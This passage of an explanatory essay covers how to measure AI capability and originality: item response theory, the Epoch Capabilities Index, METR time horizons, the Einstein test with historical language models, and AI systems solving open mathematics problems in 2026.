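- $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability.
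- $b$ is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.
- $a$ is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.

The formula shows exactly what happens at a ceiling. Suppose a test has 20 questions, all with $a=1.5$ and $b=2$. A test-taker with an ability of 4 should score 19.05 on average, and one with an ability of 6 should score 19.95. The gap of 0.9 is about as large as the random variation in the weaker test-taker's own score, and the weaker one gets all 20 right 38% of the time. Harder questions separate the two easily:

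| Difficulty of the 20 questions | Expected score at ability 4 | Expected score at ability 6 | Typical error in estimating an ability of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.05 | 19.95 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.65 | 16.35 | 0.4 |

The two test-takers don't even have to answer the same questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook, gives special attention to the Rasch model, in which every question has the same discrimination. In that model, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are $e^{a(\theta-b)}$. If we divide one test-taker's odds on a question by another's, the difficulty cancels out:

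$$\frac{e^{a(\theta_1-b)}}{e^{a(\theta_2-b)}}=e^{a(\theta_1-\theta_2)}$$

With $a=1.5$, an advantage of two units multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 20 on every question. So a tester who has worked out how difficult each question is can give weak models an easy test and strong ones a hard test, and still place them all on one scale.

The scale can extend above the best humans as long as some AI systems solve questions that people cannot. But if every test-taker fails a question, the results are the same whether its difficulty is 10 or 100, so the scale reaches only slightly beyond the strongest system available.

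No value of $\theta$ marks the beginning of genius. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so an ability of 4 could just as well be written as 14.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its index, the ECI, estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model, a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark, and how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. In June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks. No model needs to be tested on all of them, because models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put them all on one scale.

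Suppose an older model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and a newer model has taken only the hard one, scoring 60%. If both benchmarks are equally steep, we can use odds again. On the hard benchmark, the newer model's odds are 1.5, six times the older model's 0.25. The older model's odds on the easy benchmark are 9, so we can estimate odds of 54 for the newer one, or a score of about 98%. The index can compare models from years apart in this way, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy to be informative.

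Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the overall index. METR has also used the index to detect faster AI progress at Anthropic, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

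The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary, so Astra's score of 166 resembles a genius's IQ only by coincidence. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If it had given them 0 and 100 instead, Astra would have 180. Epoch calls a value on the index an abstract number and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

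The size of a step on the index is also partly a matter of convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The essay contrasts this with Elo, the chess rating system, where the difference between two players' ratings corresponds to a chance of winning. If a one-unit advantage gives a 73% chance of winning, a two-unit advantage gives an 88% chance. Elo ratings also have no upper limit, because a stronger opponent always provides a harder test. Chess programs are now rated far above any human, though a rating measures only how well a player does against other players.

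A high score on the index does not show that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If "genius" implied at least the competence of a good colleague, even the highest index score so far would not be enough to show it.

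### Rating what a task demands

José Hernández-Orallo, Lexin Zhou and colleagues place questions on a scale differently. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand a question can make, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model applies the rubrics to every question in a benchmark. A tested system's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

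For example, a question about a contract might rate 4 for legal knowledge and 1 for arithmetic, while a tax problem might rate 2 for legal knowledge and 4 for arithmetic. If a system fails the first and solves the second, the ratings suggest that it lacks the legal knowledge the contract question requires, which a single index value could not show.

The difficulty now comes from the content of the question, so a tester can rate a problem that nobody has solved. This avoids the limit of item response theory but relies on judgment. Raters may misjudge what an unsolved problem requires, and a proof that seemed to need a new theory sometimes needs only a clever trick. A rubric could include a top level called "genius", but the description of that level would have to come from some prior idea of what geniuses do.

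### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a scale based on human working time, which is easier to picture than an abstract unit. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on the tasks the model completes.

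METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate:

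$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of $t$ as the difficulty and $\beta$ as the discrimination.

GPT-5 had an even chance of success overall on tasks at its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chances varied from task to task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

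#### The latest figures

The time horizon of AI models has grown quickly. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

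The update also included open-ended tasks, where the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment about quality, which is harder to train because no program can check the answer.

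#### Requiring 80% instead of 50%

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. GPT-5's time horizon is 137 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gives GPT-6 horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes at the same two levels. However, the 12-hour figure matches METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's list had no result for GPT-6 at the time.

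The formula gives the size of the drop. Setting $p=0.8$ and solving for $t$ yields

$$h_{80}=h\times 2^{-1.386/\beta}$$

so a smaller $\beta$ means a larger drop. It was a factor of about 5.5 for GPT-5 and 10 for the newer model. If we extend both curves to 99% reliability, GPT-5's horizon is about 29 seconds and the newer model's is about 19, which would make the older model the better one for work that must almost never fail.

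That reversal is probably not real. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found that a curve with the same $\beta$ for every model predicts success better than METR's original method. With a shared $\beta$, every model's horizon falls by the same factor, so the difference between 5.5 and 10 may be mostly noise.

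#### Why long horizons are uncertain

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31; the other times were estimates. The newest models also failed few of the tasks, which is the ceiling effect again. If a model solves nearly every task, the data can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

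The November update adds much longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive, and the human times are uncertain even for shorter ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the older data. METR's method ignores people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. But the doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

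A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks that take months, so anyone forecasting when AI will complete a year's work has to assume one.

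METR's tasks also have clearer instructions and a more definite way to check success than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. For September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate. That estimate works out to about 12 minutes.

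Part of that gap comes from extrapolation, because Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons instead of using horizons that METR had measured. If a model's 50% horizon is 40 hours and falls tenfold at 80% reliability, the 80% horizon is 4 hours, or 20 times OpenAI's figure. That difference is still enough to mislead an employer who took METR's number as a guarantee of performance on ordinary work.

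#### Is a long horizon a sign of genius?

A ten-year horizon would not by itself show genius, though it would be astonishing. Duration measures how much work a task takes, and many long tasks, such as rewriting a bank's old software, need patience and competence more than exceptional ability. A short task can require genius if it depends on an idea that only a few people would ever have.

The scale also works poorly for problems no human has solved, which matter most here. METR can time only tasks that someone has finished, and it has to estimate the rest. No human had solved the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI's model did, so we can't say how many hours of human work that solution represents.

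### Bringing the label in from outside

None of these scales has a natural point where genius begins, but a tester could set one. They could give the hardest questions to a group that most people would accept as geniuses, such as winners of the top prizes in mathematics. They would then estimate each person's ability with the item response formula and mark the group's median on the scale. A model above the mark would be better at those questions than a typical prizewinner, but whether to call that genius would depend on the choice of group.

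Judging people and machines against the same mark would require both to find roughly the same questions difficult, and often they do not. People found ARC-AGI-1 puzzles easy when AI systems still failed most of them, and computers instantly do long multiplication that most people find hard. If the order of difficulty differs, where a model falls relative to the mark depends on which questions the tester included. Setting a separate mark for each ability, using only questions that pass a check for measurement invariance, would reduce the problem.

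Even a well-chosen threshold would cover only the first meaning of genius, exceptional ability. Every question on such a test needs an answer that a grader can recognize as right, and usually somebody already knows that answer. But prizewinners became famous for answering questions that nobody had answered before, and sometimes for being the first to ask them.

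## Testing for original discovery

A test of originality needs questions whose answers the system cannot have seen. One approach is to hide everything written after a famous discovery and see whether the system can make the discovery itself. The tester can check the result against the known answer, but hiding that answer from a language model is very hard. Another approach is to use unsolved problems, which have no known answer to hide, though nobody knows beforehand how difficult they are. Researchers tried both approaches in 2026, and the results look almost contradictory. Models trained on old texts failed to rediscover modern physics, while the strongest models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

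### The Einstein test

In May 2026 five researchers from four countries proposed the Einstein test, which asks whether an AI given only the knowledge of a past date can make a great discovery that followed. It works like this:

1. The developer gives a testing team the system's architecture, specification and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a breakthrough that the system has not seen, such as special relativity, and assembles everything people knew before it (in this case, before 1905). The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but it gets no other outside knowledge.
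3. The testing team tells the system which unsolved problems scientists faced at the time.
4. A group of experts acts as a research assistant. If the system asks for an experiment, they supply the result, provided that scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. Otherwise they reply that the experiment isn't feasible. The system can then design a different one, and the experts have to see that someone carries it out.
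5. The system works until it announces an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who described it at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a *Nature* feature, reports that Hassabis would train a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

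A complete library of 1911 would already contain the central idea of general relativity. In the position paper *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) explains that Einstein had the idea in 1907, while writing a review of relativity. Einstein realized that a person falling freely from a roof feels no gravity, and concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects. He published the idea, but took until November 1915 to find the right mathematics. A tester who wants to know whether a system can come up with the idea itself should end the library in 1906.

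### Leaks, hints, trials and the pass mark

The test's proposers deliberately left the technical details to historians, AI experts and scientists in each field. Those details could easily decide who passes.

The most obvious problem is that modern text can leak into the training data. A 300-token summary of relativity (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads) makes up about one billionth of a collection of 260 billion tokens, so a filter can remove nearly all the modern text and still leave the answer in.

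The wording of the question can also give the answer away. The proposers warn against this, but one of their examples for special relativity is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905. Zahavy recounts that Henri Poincaré treated the altered time in the equations as "fictitious", and that Einstein's radical step was to treat it as real time. Asking the system to explain time dilation tells it that the effect is real, so it doesn't have to make Einstein's step itself.

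Enough attempts will produce a success by luck, as in human careers, and a tester who knows the answer will notice the one sentence that resembles it. The tester should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, and the system should pick its own best answer before anyone compares it with the historical discovery.

Formal equivalence is a clear but harsh pass mark for a theory made of equations. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found equations very close to the final ones of general relativity, wrongly rejected them, and published a flawed draft instead. A system that produced the 1913 draft from a 1906 library would fail the test, even though it would astonish any physicist. For a discovery such as natural selection, which Darwin explained without equations, it is unclear what formal equivalence would mean.

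### GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a simple version of the test in a project named Machina Mirabilis. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. Hla used modern models in its later training, which is another way modern ideas could have entered.

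The prompts contained a lot of help. They included descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the assumptions that conflicted with those observations. For general relativity, Hla even included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating elevator.

张 reports that GPT-1900 failed in most cases and usually imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. One of its more interesting answers, to a question about the photoelectric effect, was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta.

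Hla drew only a cautious conclusion from such answers, and there is a good reason for caution in this case. Isaac Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and books from before 1900 discuss his theory at length, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. Einstein's idea also came with an equation. He proposed that each quantum carries an energy $h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency of the light and $h$ is a constant, so the fastest electrons should leave the metal with energy

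$$K = h\nu - W$$

where $W$ is the energy an electron needs to escape. This says that brighter light releases more electrons but not faster ones, and that their top energy rises in a straight line with frequency. Experimenters could check both claims. A sentence about pulses predicts neither, so a tester could reasonably require the equation.

### A larger model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. The paper suggests testing such models on inventions and ideas that came soon after the cutoff, such as a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

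Their model, talkie, shows how hard it is to prevent leaks. It picked up some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although the team had filtered its training text for anachronisms. A filter can miss misdated documents and old books with modern introductions or footnotes. The team also used Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behavior. After this training, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern chatbot.

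Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) partly blocked this route in *A Language Model from 1913*. When they taught their model, TypewriterLM, to answer questions, every example answer could contain only words from a particular old document, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

One of talkie's successes was writing programs in Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed it a few examples and asked for new programs. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. But all the correct programs were either a single line or a small change to an example, so they fall far short of an original invention like the computer.

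### Why these failures say little

A historical model can fail because language models lack originality, or because this particular model is too weak to reason about physics at all. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions from school science exams:

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
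| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Nearly all these questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900 did no better than that on the harder set. The comparison is a little unfair, since some questions assume modern knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and a "modern twin" (the same design trained on recent web pages) fell by about half. Even so, a model that scores no better than chance on school science was unlikely to discover relativity.

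The main cause is a shortage of old text. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie and almost 700 times as many as GPT-1900. Old text is also full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages with the same computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They have also used mainly English text, although Einstein and many other leading physicists of the time published in German.

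We can put a number on how little a failure tells us. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a sufficiently strong language model could make a discovery of this kind. After a failure, the odds on $H$ become

$$\frac{P(H\mid\text{fail})}{P(\text{not }H\mid\text{fail})}=\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid H)}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose a model as weak as GPT-1900 would fail 99% of the time even if $H$ were true, and always if $H$ were false. Its failure then multiplies the odds of $H$ by 0.99, so someone who thought $H$ was 50% likely should now think it is 49.7% likely. A success without leaks or hints would be very strong evidence for $H$, so the experiment is still worth repeating with bigger models.

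*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids old text by giving modern models landmark discoveries restated as puzzles, without the technical terms that would identify them. This lets testers use the strongest systems available, but those systems are also the most likely to recognize where a puzzle comes from. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, apparently recognized ARC puzzles from bare grids of numbers.

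### Three problems nobody had solved

Open problems let a tester use a model at full strength without worrying that it has read the answer, provided a literature search confirms that nobody has published one. Three results from 2026 show what AI systems can do under these conditions.

In 1946 Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ pairs. A carefully scaled square grid does better, though its advantage grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the grid, so that for any $\varepsilon>0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of points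 with more than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) says the new part of the proof was a combination of techniques from two fields of mathematics. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted by 张, considers it a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He adds that it still built on ideas already in the literature. People supplied the question, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

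**The Jacobian conjecture.** This problem concerns maps built from polynomials. For example, the map

$$(x,y)\mapsto(x+y^2,\;y)$$

moves every point of the plane, and $(u,v)\mapsto(u-v^2,v)$ moves every point back. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. For this map it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture held that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original one. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. Checking it is easy, since anyone can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different points land in the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in July 2026 that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

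The machine produced the counterexample, but at first nobody could see why it worked. Shalyt and colleagues describe how others then reverse-engineered it, explained it in geometric terms and generalized it.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's solution shows that it doesn't, because the speed can become infinite in a finite time under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

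How much people contributed is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is still a great achievement, but the decisive idea may have come from people who were working with AI. According to a post on Planet Musings, a collection of physics blogs, the result means less for physics than early rumors suggested, because OpenAI did not solve the equations themselves, which would have meant understanding turbulence.

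### How unusual was 2026?

Three famous results could be luck, so a count over a fixed list of problems is better evidence. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The total includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge solved working with internal Claude models.

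Older data give a similar picture of how slow progress used to be. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them are still open a century after someone proposes them. At that rate, the number of problems out of 100 that mathematicians would solve in six months is

$$100\times\left(1-2^{-0.5/100}\right)\approx 0.35$$

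The actual figure was about 90 times higher. This ratio is rough, because the two lists are different and AI Impacts warns that its own is probably biased, but only an enormous bias could account for a gap this large.

djbinder found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a machine can search for by trying many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people obtained over the past decade.

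A test of original discovery should also count failures. When OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems in the summer of 2026, Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI's October release was more informative. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. About 63% of the results are full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried, and most of the rest settle special cases. OpenAI later withdrew three of the 372 results.

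Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 worth of computation. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is less than a month's salary for many mathematicians. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that nearly all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, so people contributed little to each one beyond the question. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check the other prompts for hints.

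Epoch AI maintains a list called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which anyone can use to run this kind of test independently. Each problem comes with a program that can check a proposed solution, even though nobody knows one yet. Because the list is public, everyone can see which problems a system has failed to solve.

On the achievement account of genius, results like these would more than qualify a human mathematician. Originality is harder to judge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different field. He was stunned to find it in two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions, to problems that he writes "could not be farther apart". In Boden's terms, the solutions combine familiar ideas, though in places where experts hadn't thought to use them.

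Others should also be able to build on a work of genius, and it takes time to find out whether they can. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers could use them to do all sorts of new things. When hundreds of papers arrive on one day, understanding them may take years.

### Is solving a problem different from posing one?

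People had posed all of these problems, often after a lot of work. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that many of AI's best-known successes are on questions Erdős left behind. Erdős sometimes stated his problems unclearly, so the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. The historian Benjamin Breen sees the same pattern outside mathematics, observing in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that models do best where experts have already identified the problems and someone can clearly prove or disprove a solution.

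This is a serious objection to calling the 2026 results genius, because some of the greatest discoveries began with a question nobody else was asking.

#### Zahavy's missing "jump"

Zahavy gives the most detailed argument that language models cannot make original discoveries. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from a rule, induction is finding a rule that fits many examples, and abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising, often from very little data.

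Zahavy argues that general relativity required abduction. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its only known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers had tried to explain by an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so nothing would have pushed it to rethink space and time. Einstein instead imagined what it would feel like to fall. Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but says language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing those assumptions because they have only text and no experience of the physical world.

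One weakness in the argument, which Zahavy partly concedes, is that prediction errors are not the only sign that a theory needs replacing. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity rules out influences faster than light. Zahavy agrees that a model could find contradictions like this in the scientific literature, much as it finds bugs in code. That would give it a reason to look for a new theory even if the old one's predictions were almost perfect. The claim about bodily experience is also a conjecture, and Zahavy offers no experiment to support it. The elevator thought experiment fits into a few sentences, and language models have read many descriptions of falling, so they may not need a body to come up with it.

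Zahavy's paper describes ARC puzzles as tests of abduction, because two to five examples are too few for induction and nobody states the rule. Since January 2026, GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of those puzzles and nearly all of the interactive games that followed them. Zahavy could fairly reply that the puzzles require no imagined physical experience, and that their designers guarantee there is a rule to find. But the claim that remains is much narrower, that language models can't find a new principle when nobody has told them one is missing.

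The mathematical results don't refute that narrower claim. Zahavy limits the proposed remedy, giving AI a realistic simulation of the physical world, to the physical sciences, but also says that every field needs abductive jumps. If Mullainathan is right that the unit-distance proof introduced new abstractions, a language model has made at least small jumps.

#### Theory building in physics

Shalyt and colleagues make a more moderate case. They think AI can be creative, and they cite the unit-distance and Jacobian results as evidence. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories. Category A covers new solutions and predictions, such as a weather forecast or a protein's shape. Category B covers new equations and laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Category C covers new mathematical frameworks and principles, such as calculus or general relativity. AI systems have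 made discoveries in A and B, but the entry for C in their table of example AI discoveries is a question mark.

They argue that AI lacks judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space", they write, and the hard part is estimating how much an idea would achieve and how much work it would take. Einstein, for example, worked on relativity for a decade. Great physicists often make these estimates by gut feeling but rarely write down how, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most experts would accept, but a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

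How much the question mark matters depends on how often we would expect AI to make discoveries in Category C, which are very rare. Suppose human physicists make one every ten years. Over six months, the expected number is 0.05, and the chance of seeing none is about 95%. If AI worked at the human rate, we could conclude nothing from its failure to produce one so far. But if AI had sped up theory building as much as it sped up the solving of famous mathematical problems, by a factor of about 90, the expected number would be 4.5, and the chance of seeing none would be $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1%.

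Theory building has probably not accelerated nearly as much as problem solving, but this doesn't show that AI is incapable of it. Physicists may need years to recognize a new framework, and testing one can require expensive experiments. Developers have also mostly used their systems on problems with checkable answers, so part of the gap may come from that choice.

Solving and posing problems also overlap more than the objection suggests. A long proof depends on many intermediate claims that nobody has stated before, and whoever finds the proof has to decide which of them are worth trying to prove. Computer programs have also proposed new conjectures for decades. Shalyt and colleagues mention Graffiti, which did so in graph theory. It is still unclear whether machines can pose important questions without a person to choose among them.

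### Evidence that would separate the two abilities

The cleanest experiment would vary who poses a question and who solves it. Examples already exist for each combination:

| | People solve it | AI solves it |
|---|---|---|
| **People pose it** | Ordinary research | The 2026 results in mathematics |
| **AI poses it** | Conjectures from programs such as Graffiti | Automated research agents such as Sakana's AI Scientist |

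Nobody can compare these examples fairly, because the fields and the effort differ so much. A tester could ask twenty specialists and an AI system to write the same number of research questions in one field. A single AI solver would then work on every question, with the same budget for each. After a year or two, experts who didn't know who wrote each question would judge how important the results were. Because the solver was the same, any consistent difference in importance would come from the questions. The judges should also rate the unsolved questions, or the system could win by posing easy ones. They should also check that the system hadn't copied its questions from published lists.

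A historical test could measure the same thing by starting with no hints and adding them one at a time. For general relativity, with a library that ends in 1906, the stages might be:

| What the system gets | What success would show |
|---|---|
| Only the library, and a request to say what in physics most needs replacing | It can find the question as well as the answer |
| A statement that Newton's gravity conflicts with special relativity | It can resolve a conflict that somebody else has noticed |
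| The elevator thought experiment | It can turn somebody else's picture into a principle |
| The principle and the mathematics of curved space | It can work out the consequences |

Zahavy expects current models to manage only the last stage. GPT-1900 usually failed even with help listed in the middle of this table. The test would also give partial credit, which the original Einstein test does not.

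Historical models may remain too weak for this for years, but testers can use invented worlds instead. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) puts AI systems in simulated worlds with strange laws, such as hidden kinds of particles, extra dimensions or forces whose strength changes over time. The systems have to run experiments to discover these laws. No textbook describes these worlds, so a tester can use the strongest models. The tester could isolate the skill of finding the question by telling half of the systems what is odd about their world ("there is a kind of particle you cannot see") and telling the other half nothing. If the first group did much better, that would mean the systems can answer such questions but struggle to think of them.

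The tester should grade both the law that an AI system proposes and the predictions it makes. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. 张 reports that the model learned something useful from them but produced a different law for each planetary system, all of them wrong.

Tests that only change the conditions of a known problem don't measure the ability to pose questions. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on two kinds of problem in theoretical physics. The models scored between 49% and 68% at deriving published results, and between 19% and 74% at working out, without tools, what would follow if the theory were different. The second task guards against recall, and its wide range of scores suggests that it separates strong models from weak ones. But the researchers chose which assumption to change,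 a step Einstein is famous for taking himself.

Shalyt and colleagues point out that even a clear failure in real physics would need careful interpretation. If AI systems could find simple laws in invented worlds and rediscover relativity from old books, but produced no new theory of the real universe, the reason might be that no simple theory is left to find, or that nobody can yet run the experiments that would confirm one.

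## Judging a claim that general intelligence has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

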